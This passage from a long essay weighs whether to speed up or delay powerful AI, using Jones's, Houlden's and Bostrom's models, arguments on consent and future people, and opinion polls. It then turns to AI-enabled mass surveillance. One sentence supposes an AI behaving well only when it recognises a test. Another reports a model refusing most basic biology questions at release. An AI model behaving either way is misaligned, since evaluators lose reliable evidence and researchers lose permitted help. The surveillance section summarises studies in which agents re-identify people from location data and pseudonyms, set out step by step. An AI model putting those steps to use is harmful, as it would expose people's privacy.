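His second model is closer to the question here. In it, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and all the danger comes at the moment they do. AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and in one version it also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

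| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises his findings on the justifiable risk as 33 per cent with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with stronger diminishing returns, and 25 per cent if AI also halves mortality. The "2% or less" figure fits only the last row of the table, since the paper's figure in the row above is 4.9 per cent.

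Extra consumption justifies so little risk because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. In the middle row, an average American's welfare today is 6 on a scale with an upper limit of 7. Infinite wealth would make each year of life only a sixth better, and someone who died would lose those years entirely. Jones finds that even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent.

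Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, because a second century can be about as good as the first. Jones notes that longer life and extinction both change how many years people live, so one can offset the other directly. His 25 per cent figure comes from assuming a discount rate of 1 per cent and a death rate of 1 per cent, which make a life worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Fifty is three-quarters of 67, so people could accept up to a 25 per cent chance of losing everything to get the longer life. This is Bostrom's formula with a discount rate added. Their answers differ mainly because Jones assumes that AI doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom assumes that it multiplies life expectancy by 35.

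The case for a large gamble therefore depends on very large medical gains. Halving the death rate would require far more than curing cancer, which causes about one death in six. If AI cut the death rate by a sixth and brought modest growth, the same calculation would justify a risk of about 8 per cent.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes people accept less risk if AI only makes them richer, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also lengthens lives, it raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because future people would live longer too. That result comes from a discount rate chosen so that the future with AI is worth almost infinitely much, so it is a poor guide to what anyone should do.

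### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones's first model has no growth without AI, and nobody in either of his models can make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added both possibilities, which matter for deciding whether to delay AI.

Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year makes AI less attractive, because people will get richer anyway. With almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31 per cent to 14. Houlden then tried a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause usually did slightly more harm than good. It helped only when extra consumption kept most of its value and either people discounted the future very little or the pause achieved the larger cut.

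He also let people choose the length of the pause, with the yearly danger falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year they waited. His original table made pausing look worthwhile only under rather narrow conditions. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The program had found the best option among similar pause lengths but missed better ones that were much shorter or longer. With the error fixed, pausing is the best choice in some cases where the table showed no pause. The old table is still in the article, so arguments that cite it against pausing may rely on results he has since corrected.

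In Houlden's model, a pause delays growth but not cures. The model therefore leaves out the main harm that supporters of faster AI expect from a delay, and it can't settle the argument about lives either way. Houlden also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone invests in safety during it.

In his 2025 talk, Jones considered how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. American economists typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per head in a year. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10 million simulations in which the risk from AI lay anywhere between zero and 2 per cent and spending might remove all of it or almost none. On average, the best amount to spend was about 8 per cent of national income, even if people cared only about themselves. In a third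 of the simulations the best amount was nothing, usually because there was little danger or money couldn't reduce it. Spending on safety doesn't have to delay treatments. If a society can make AI safer by spending more, it should do that before it asks how much risk the cures would justify.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Bostrom's largest numbers assume that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us will almost certainly end ageing. The possible gain in lifespan is so large that doubts about this seem to matter little. If the chance were only 10 per cent, and people otherwise lived another 40 years, the expected lifespan after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to 176, but the highest acceptable risk of universal death would fall only from 97 per cent to 77. Even a 1 per cent chance would justify a 25 per cent risk.

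That should make us suspicious of the method, because anyone who follows it would risk everyone's life for a 1 per cent chance of a treatment that nobody knows how to make. Accounting for diminishing returns lowers the risk the method justifies, but not enough. With Bostrom's own curve, the 1 per cent chance still justifies a risk of about 11 per cent. One of his critics pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a very small chance of immortality.

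The simple model also assumes that only superintelligence can lengthen people's lives. If people had an even chance of gaining the same 1,400 years through ordinary medicine or narrower AI, the threshold would halve to 49 per cent. Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and at 80 per cent it grows from 6.3 years to 18. If ageing were about to slow by 90 per cent, he thinks waiting fifty years might make sense. He never estimates how likely such a slowdown is, although he gives careful schedules for safety research. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and that AI short of superintelligence might bring it about.

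The more existing tools can do for patients, the less patients need a dangerous system, which is a problem for people who cite AI's medical successes as a reason to speed up its development. If specialised models and agents like Robin could produce most of the cures, the lives saved would be a reason to use those tools widely, but a weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

The calculations also assume that a single number can represent the danger. Bostrom notes that his *x* could be the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. On that reading, deliberately killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life would just pass his simplest test. He replies that there may be other moral reasons to treat the two cases differently, and that the outcome would be extremely unequal. Jones similarly treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies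 like the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

Nobody knows how large the risk is, and that matters if waiting can reveal it. Bostrom models a case in which the risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years. These gains are small partly because he assumes rather weak tests, and they could disappear if an AI system behaved well only when it recognised a test.

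Finally, both timing models assume that people know how much a year of waiting will reduce the risk. Newer work drops this assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, studies how to pace AI when it is uncertain how productive safety work will be. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and safety work has an even chance of halving it every year or of achieving nothing. After one year the risk will be either 10 per cent or still 20, an average of 15. The expected gain is 5 points, far more than the 0.75 points that the year could lose. People would also have learned something about whether waiting works, and if it didn't, they could stop after losing one year.

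The same reasoning is also an argument against an open-ended delay. Someone who proposes waiting ten years because safety research might succeed should say what results they would expect after one or two years, and what they would do if those results didn't come.

### Harms that people survive

None of Bostrom's or Jones's models includes mass surveillance or lasting oppression. In all of them, a launch either goes well or kills people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised another possibility, that the owners of AI align it to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that the owners would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. That is a fair point about labour, but rulers have also watched and controlled people to stay in power, and they would still have that motive if machines did all the work.

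Bostrom's formula can be extended to include such an outcome. Let *x* be the chance that everyone dies, as before, and *y* the chance of lasting oppression. Let *v* be the value of a life under oppression, as a share of the value of a life after a successful launch. Launching is then better than never launching if

*x* + (1 − *v*)*y* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

If life under oppression is half as good as life after success and lasts as long, *v* is 0.5, and each percentage point of oppression risk counts as half a point of extinction risk. If life under oppression is only as good as being dead, *v* is zero and the two risks count equally. If it is worse than being dead, *v* is negative and oppression risk counts for more than extinction risk.

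A 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of oppression total 25 per cent. If success raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the largest acceptable total is 33 per cent.

| Life under oppression | *v* | Risk of extinction and oppression combined | Launch now rather than never? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as after success | 0.5 | 15% | Yes |
| No better than being dead | 0 | 25% | Yes |
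| Worse than being dead | −0.5 | 35% | No |

So a harm that both models leave out can reverse the answer without killing anyone.

The extended formula gives a much stranger result when 1,400 years are at stake. Even if oppression were certain, launching would count as an improvement as long as each year under it was worth more than a thirty-fifth of a year after success. The formula would rate 1,400 years under constant surveillance well above 40 years of ordinary freedom, which hardly anyone would choose for their children. A defender of the formula could give life under oppression a very low or negative value, but the result would then depend almost entirely on a number that neither Bostrom nor Jones has tried to estimate.

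Longer lives could also make oppression last longer. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, and other dictatorships have loosened or fallen after their rulers died. If dictators had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, people would seldom get that chance. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts longer life only as a benefit.

Including oppression also changes what a delay has to achieve. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces *x* + (1 − *v*)*y* quickly enough, and technical safety work may reduce only *x*. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is less likely to kill everyone by mistake, but a secret police force could rely on it too. To reduce *y*, people would have to spend the time on laws, courts and limits on who controls the systems. If governments instead used the delay to build surveillance with the AI they already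 have, *y* could rise while *x* fell, and people might be no safer overall.

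## Whose interests count, who must consent, and is delay a harm?

Bostrom's thresholds count only people alive today. They treat all of them as one patient with 40 years left and leave out whether that patient has agreed to the operation. Someone could accept his arithmetic and still reject the gamble on any of these grounds.

### Existing people and possible people

On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it would kill 8 billion people. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, including those whose existence depends on our choice. Extinction is far worse on this view because it also prevents every later generation from living.

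The person-affecting view counts only people who will exist whatever we choose, so it leaves out more people than it first appears to. A girl born in 2060 will exist only if her parents meet and conceive her at a particular moment, and a change as large as powerful AI would affect who meets whom. The same is true of almost everyone born decades from now, so the view leaves out nearly all of them.

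People who hold this view needn't be selfish. Many think that helping someone who exists is a kindness but creating an extra happy person isn't, since a person who never exists doesn't miss anything. The difficulty is that the view implies nothing is wrong if the last generation enjoys itself and has no children, provided everyone alive is content with that.

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument from the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste*, a paper from 2003, he estimated that our region of the universe could support more than 10²³ people if humanity settled it. Every year of delay therefore loses an enormous number of possible lives, which sounds like a reason to hurry. But stars will go on shining for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Roughly, a delay of *T* years is worth having if it cuts the risk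 of extinction by more than

Δ*r* = *T* / *L*

where *L* is the number of years the future could last. If *L* is a billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. A delay of one year is worth having if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The break-even figure for people alive today was 0.75 points, over 7 million times as much.

This argument favours safety, which doesn't always mean going slowly. If powerful AI would protect people from nuclear war or engineered pandemics, waiting a long time for it could raise the total risk of extinction, and the impersonal view would then favour speed. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that anyone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry. His recent paper develops that argument.

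### If AI replaced us

Barnett has written two essays against basing AI policy on *Astronomical Waste*. In the one described earlier, he argues that nobody would start a devastating war because they had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He thinks people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that a delay would permanently improve it, rather than just postpone a world run by AI.

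Extinction is permanent, so we can predict that it would affect the far future. But Barnett's objection still weakens the argument somewhat. Nobody could measure a change in risk of a ten-millionth of a percentage point, or even tell whether a particular pause would raise or lower the risk by that much. If effects that small can decide the matter, a slight mistake about their direction reverses the recommendation, so the argument can show that safety matters enormously without identifying which policies are safe.

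Barnett's other main objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. A large enough asteroid could end civilisation for good, but an AI that killed everyone would remain, and might build its own civilisation and settle the stars. For a strict utilitarian, who counts the welfare of all sentient beings equally, the loss might then be 8 billion lives rather than 10²³. In his second essay, Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to ordinary generational turnover, in which everyone alive dies within a century or so and other people take over.

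Barnett's critics replied that he was shifting the burden of proof. They argued that it is a very strong claim to say an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and that AI might not be conscious at all. One of them added that people share genes and a culture with their descendants, which means much of what they care about survives them. Barnett answered that AI learns from human writing, and that we should suspend judgement because an AI civilisation could be better or worse than ours.

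Suspending judgement about the value of an AI civilisation isn't enough for Barnett's argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it would be as valuable as ours and a 10 per cent chance that it would feel nothing and be worth nothing. A takeover would then lose a tenth of the future's expected value. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point instead of a ten-millionth, which hardly weakens the argument for delay. Barnett needs the two civilisations to be worth almost exactly the same on average, or the AI one to be worth more. If an AI killed 8 billion people in a takeover, that would be some evidence that it treats others badly.

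Barnett also objects that counting 10²³ possible lives reduces billions of living people to a "rounding error". He calls this a ghastly moral stance that he would reject even if AI were more dangerous than he thinks. Many people who worry about extinction would agree, and people can care about future generations without multiplying by 10²³. For example, if extinction counted as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the break-even cut for a year's delay would fall from 0.75 points to 0.075.

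The two sides disagree less about what follows if only people alive today count. When Barnett argued that a ten-year pause wasn't worth a one-percentage-point cut in risk, one critic agreed that a pause does more harm than good if future lives count for nothing and each year of it cuts risk by less than about one point. But the critic expected a larger cut. Their remaining disagreement is partly about how much a pause would reduce risk (Δ*r*), which philosophy can't settle.

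### Who gains most from speed?

People alive today have different interests in when AI arrives. About one in a thousand 25-year-old Americans dies within a year, compared with about one in twenty 80-year-olds. If AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points to be in a 25-year-old's interest, and by about 5 points to be in an 80-year-old's.

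Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. Many philosophers and economists are *prioritarians*, who think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that on this view AI should arrive even earlier than his main results suggest. He finds that the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but don't close it.

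One objection is that the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because people are often ill and lonely then, and that successful AI might change this. Even now, most old people want to go on living. In a 1998 study, Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

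His claim about the poor is weaker, because new treatments usually reach them last. Drug combinations that control HIV became available in rich countries in 1996. By the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, around 2 per cent of those in need. More than 20 million Africans take them today, after generic versions and foreign aid brought the price down. Hepatitis C treatment has also spread slowly, as described earlier.

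A wait like that matters most to people who are already ill. Suppose a sick woman has five years left on average, and a treatment would give her 25 years from the day she received it. If AI delivered the treatment at once, having AI a year sooner would add about 3.6 years to her life expectancy. If the treatment took another ten years to reach her country, she would have a 14 per cent chance of living to receive it, and having AI a year sooner would add about six months. She would face the same danger from the launch in both cases. Speed therefore benefits old or sick people who can get new medicine early the most, and most of them live in rich countries.

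Barnett might answer that general-purpose AI would also build factories and staff clinics, so the poor wouldn't have to wait as long as they did for HIV drugs. That could happen, and even if the wait stayed long, discovering treatments sooner would still help healthy young people in poor countries by bringing those treatments to them sooner. But nearly 5 million children under five die every year, mostly in poorer countries and mostly from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. Anyone who wants speed mainly out of concern for the worst off should probably start with these children.

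A grandmother may prefer a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandson may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but they do so only among people who are already alive. The grandmother may also want a safer launch for the great-grandchildren she hopes to have, who can't yet want an earlier one for her sake, so concern for future descendants makes people more cautious overall.

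### Who has agreed to the risk?

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation omits that preference even though it belongs to someone alive today. He suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He doubts that most would accept 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, and expects them to find the question absurd. Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to reply that these people don't understand what they really want, and he doesn't favour paternalism that carries a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

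Barnett, by contrast, thinks people care a lot about themselves and their families but very little about the species. Across the world they are having fewer children, and they keep burning cheap fossil fuels. He offers a thought experiment with two possible futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia, then humanity dies out painlessly and aliens take over. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and dies in pain, but other humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the two futures differ in so many other ways that this choice would show only that there are limits to what people would accept to avoid extinction.

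The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran a fairer test in 2019. They asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought that the step from 80 per cent to everybody was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, far better than the present, more than three-quarters thought so. So Barnett is right that most people don't initially think about the survival of the species, but many of them come to care about it when they consider what it would mean.

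When readers put similar objections to Bostrom online, he agreed that people have wider preferences. He said the person-affecting view wasn't the one he would endorse all things considered. He treats it as one part of a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several ethical theories, and he sees value in working out what each implies. He also argued that governments put present citizens far ahead of possible future people, since they spend much more on today's voters than on nuclear waste or the climate and often leave debts to the next generation. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive has a good time. Bostrom asked whether his earlier papers deserved condemnation too, since they took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave.

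That is a good defence of the paper as philosophy, but Haggstrom worries more about how people will use it. He thinks the stated limits let Bostrom disown the conclusions when challenged, while politicians and AI executives remember only that large risks are worth taking. His concern isn't limited to arguments for speed. In a 2016 book, he also worried that politicians would take literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

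Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs a competent adult's permission to operate, even when the operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life. With superintelligence, a few companies are making that decision for 8 billion people. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

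However, a majority can't consent for everyone else. If 60 per cent of people voted to go ahead, the other 40 per cent would still bear the risk. If 60 per cent voted to wait, some of the minority would die of diseases that AI might have cured, without having agreed to the delay. The world's median age is about 31, so in a vote on self-interest alone, people with time to wait would usually outvote people without it. The result would also depend on how the question was worded, since someone might reasonably prefer building superintelligence now to never building it, but prefer waiting two years to building it now.

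Any vote has these problems, and they don't justify the present arrangement, in which nobody has asked the public. The consent of a large majority would at least be better than the consent of a few executives. But Haggstrom's rule also needs a default for when neither side can win a solid majority, which he thinks should be to wait and his opponents think should be to go ahead.

### Is blocking a cure a harm?

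In the debate over Barnett's essay, both sides relied on analogies to decide whether delay counts as a harm by default. Barnett wrote that if he got cancer and someone prevented the cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed him, even if they preferred to call it a "foregone benefit". A critic answered that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an official who turned down the research grant. In the critic's view, the factory harms people, while the scientist only fails to help them.

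Barnett replied that a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient. Likewise, Barnett argued, a government that forbids companies to develop AI is blocking medical progress by force, which is different from merely declining to contribute to it. The critic accepted that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force makes the difference, since a surgeon who gets bored and walks out mid-operation harms the patient too. The critic added that if someone forces a scientist to retire, the person wronged is the scientist, not everyone who might one day have used the scientist's discoveries.

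The critic seems right that the two claims differ in force. The patient on the table has a claim on the surgeon because the surgeon has taken on the case and begun the operation. Nobody yet has that kind of claim on a cure that a future AI might find. This difference matters for blame, and it makes Andreessen's phrase "a form of murder" a bad description of a pause, but it matters less for deciding what to do. The critic soon conceded that someone who dies is harmed, and that the real question was who is responsible. A government choosing between two policies should want to know how many people would die under each, whatever it calls those deaths.

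Both analogies also leave out half of the problem. Barnett's surgeon endangers only the patient, who presumably agreed to the operation. A closer comparison would be a surgeon whose equipment might blow up the hospital. The gunman might then be a safety inspector, and whether he was right to step in would depend on how likely an explosion was. The factory analogy leaves out the benefits, and would be closer if the factory also made medicine.

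The two sides start from different defaults, which determine who has to prove what. Barnett favours a presumption of liberty, under which development goes ahead unless those who want to stop it show that a delay would reduce the risk enough. He argues that freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty, and doubts that Britain should have industrialised more cautiously. His opponents begin from the rule that nobody may expose others to a serious danger without good reason, so companies must show that their systems are safe, and waiting needs no further defence until they do. Since nobody has measured either the risk or how much a delay would reduce it, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses the argument.

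If all deaths count equally, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by roughly 0.75 percentage points. For someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, the threshold depends on who they think is causing the deaths. It is about 0.375 points if they think AI companies are, and 1.5 points if they think the government is. Two people can therefore share every belief about AI and medicine and still have thresholds that differ by a factor of four. Each presumption has some merit, but liberty usually gives way when one person's project endangers other people. Companies can design a nuclear reactor freely, for example, but they need a licence to run one.

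### Patients who would rather wait

People with the most to gain from a cure sometimes want slower AI progress. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. She hoped that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6, would be a disappointment, even though she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with the mutation gets breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson's mother, who also has the mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the article. Amodei mentored her when she was a student, and they shared a dream of using AI to detect cancer.

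One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI learns fastest where it can experiment freely and generate endless data, as it can in chess but not in cancer research. She also thinks researchers aren't yet making full use of the AI they already have. Her own students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code, and one had just brought her a medical discovery made that way.

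Her other reason is that powerful AI will do much more than medical research, and institutions aren't ready for it. Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use it to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Within days the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. If The Atlantic's account is typical, releasing models before the safeguards are ready can delay medical benefits as well as bring them forward.

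Under Andreessen's manifesto, Pierson's death would count as a form of murder if faster AI could have prevented it. That accusation sounds odd when she is asking for the delay herself. But she can accept the risk only for herself, and another woman with the same mutation might want AI as fast as possible. Pierson is also sacrificing less than the headline implies, because she doubts that the cure is coming. Amodei and Piper expect rapid cures and still want slower AI, so their position is in some ways harder for accelerationists to answer.

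Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biology, doubts that even a cure for cancer would settle the matter. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) observes that AI executives who agree on little else have settled on curing cancer as their best argument. She thinks they misjudge what people fear. Anthropic's 2026 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans found that 64 per cent worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Teslo argues that work gives people status, purpose and some control over their lives, and that a cure for cancer would replace none of these. She considers curing disease a noble mission, but not worth it if most people became permanently unnecessary.

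Her evidence for this reading is that Americans overwhelmingly prefer a response to AI that creates good-paying jobs over one that gives them income from the government. That fits her view, but a simpler explanation is that a good-paying job may bring in more money than a government payment would. We also can't tell from her argument how fast AI should go. If AI is going to make most workers unnecessary, a two-year delay will give them only two more years of work unless someone uses the time to change what happens next. She does show that counting lives saved and lost is not enough, since a person could expect to live longer because of AI and still reasonably think that it had made life worse.

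### What the public says

Americans consistently favour caution in polls. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

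An Axios Harris poll published that May came closer to the question about medicine, because it mentioned a drawback of going slowly. It asked whether companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or move quickly and accept some mistakes. Seventy-seven per cent wanted them to go slowly. The preference was strongest among baby boomers, who, according to Bostrom's analysis, have more to gain from speed than younger people. They may not expect AI to lengthen their lives, or they may care about their grandchildren more than he assumes.

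The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the answer, and few people will object to the words "safe and controllable", but the result is in line with Gallup's.

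Anthropic's much larger 2026 survey suggests that Americans haven't become relaxed about AI since then. But it measured people's fears, and someone who fears losing a job may still want new medicines quickly.

These results count against the claim that the public is demanding faster AI. They fall well short of the informed consent that Haggstrom wants, partly because Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Most of the questions also make caution seem to have no downside. "Breakthroughs" could mean better phones, and none of the questions mentioned people dying while they waited. A more revealing question would be whether people would accept a one-year delay in new treatments, leading to perhaps 15 million more deaths worldwide, if it cut the chance of human extinction from 5 per cent to 4. Pollsters could then vary the numbers to find where people switch sides. Comparing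 those points with the ones Bostrom's and Jones's formulas predict would show how far real preferences differ from those in the models.

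## How does AI make mass surveillance easier?

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million. It opened letters and tapped telephones on an enormous scale, but officers had to read the letters and listen to the tapes, so it could closely watch only part of the population. AI can now do much of that reading and listening for very little money. Bostrom's and Jones's models leave out this harm, so anyone who relies on them has to assess it separately.

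Watching a whole population takes five kinds of work:

1. Collecting data. Phones, cameras, bank cards and websites already do this automatically. AI helps mainly by turning speech and video into text that a computer can search. Encryption still keeps many messages out of reach, unless somebody finds a way to break it.
2. Linking the data to a person. A list of places a phone has been is of little use to the police until they know whose phone it is.
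3. Inferring what the data don't state, such as someone's religion, health or politics.
4. Choosing whom to act on. Officers have to pick a few names out of millions.
5. Acting. Somebody has to question people, arrest them or cancel their passports.

Until recently, linking, inferring and choosing took a lot of human work. Language models have greatly reduced the work needed for all three, but acting still depends mostly on people.

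### The price of reading everyone's words

Suppose a government wants to read 10,000 tokens of text a day from each of 300 million people, slightly fewer than live in the United States. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, so this is about 7,500 words per person, which would cover most people's messages, emails and searches, plus some transcribed speech. The total is 3 trillion tokens a day.

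Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give a price of $0.626 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The daily bill would be

3,000,000 × $0.626 ≈ $1.9 million

A 100-token note on each person, at $5 per million tokens of output, would add $150,000. The government would spend about $740 million a year, or $2.47 a person. It could spend less by having a cheaper model skim everything and pass on only what looked suspicious. The computing power already exists. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 14 times as much as this scheme would need.

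People read far more slowly than AI. At 250 words a minute, an officer needs half an hour to read one person's 7,500 words, and can read 16 people's words in an eight-hour day. If all the Stasi's full-time employees had done nothing else, they would have covered about 9 per cent of East Germans. Reading the words of 300 million people would take nearly 19 million officers.

A secret police force with as many full-time staff per person as the Stasi would need about 1.7 million of them for a population of 300 million. At $60,000 each, they would cost $100 billion a year, over 130 times the AI bill. This comparison overstates AI's cost advantage, because Stasi officers also followed, questioned and jailed people. The government would also have to obtain the text, which could easily cost more than reading it.

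### Putting names to anonymous data

Companies often remove people's names from data before they sell or publish it. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested in October how well AI agents can still identify the people. The test used 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person, without the name. Agents then tried to identify the interviewee using up to ten web searches, with results from the forum blocked.

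The five best of 15 set-ups each named between 47 and 48.3 per cent of the people correctly. Three models could name 15 to 28 per cent from their training alone, without searching. The agents also gave many wrong names, but when the six strongest set-ups that could search reported high confidence in a name, they were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time.

Ordinary precautions gave only limited protection. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that agents could identify and masked details such as the names of places and organisations, but at least one agent still identified 85 per cent of them. Telling the models to protect privacy cut their success from 75 to 22 per cent, but they had already found the name in 37 per cent of the cases where they withheld it. A government running its own copy of a model would leave that instruction out.

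Everyone in this test had public pages, so the results don't apply to the average person. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They had no list of the real names, so they may have missed some, but most of the interviewees were evidently much harder to find than the people in the test.

People can also reveal who they are through what they ask a chatbot. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (September 2026) used more than 175,000 conversations from over 25,000 users to test whether an AI company could recognise the author of an anonymous prompt. The attack matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of the users in one dataset, but for only about 10 per cent in another. Both results were measured at a false-match rate of 10 per cent, which is far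 too high to pick one stranger out of millions without other evidence.

Location data is easier to use, because few people share both a home and a workplace. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. The agents then worked as follows:

1. They found where the phone spent its nights and its working hours, and turned those places into addresses.
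2. They checked a public register of buildings to see whether the home was a house or a block of flats.
3. They searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who lived at one address and worked at the other.

The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were correct. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, with no human help. In 2007 a researcher looked up drivers' homes in an online phone directory and could name only about 5 per cent of the drivers. The agents did worst with people who appeared in few public listings.

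In 2019 the New York Times obtained a file of more than 50 billion locations from 12 million American phones. The file came from a data broker, a company that buys and sells personal information. At $2.24 per phone, trying to name every owner would cost about $27 million. Almost any government could afford that, though the success rate might be quite different outside Switzerland, which has unusually convenient registers.

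Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other identifying details. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users weren't hiding their identities, so someone who is careful would be harder to identify.

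In a larger test, the same researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000. When they tuned their system so that only one match in a hundred was wrong, it found 45 per cent of the accounts. An older method that researchers had developed to unmask Netflix customers found 0.1 per cent. Having more candidates made people harder to find, but only somewhat. When one match in ten could be wrong, the system found 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project 27 per cent among 100 million, although that is far more candidates than they tested.

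They also found that people who write more are much easier to identify. When they split each film fan's Reddit comments into two accounts, the system matched 3 per cent of the pairs that mentioned only one film in common, and 48 per cent of those that mentioned ten or more.

### Inferring what people never said

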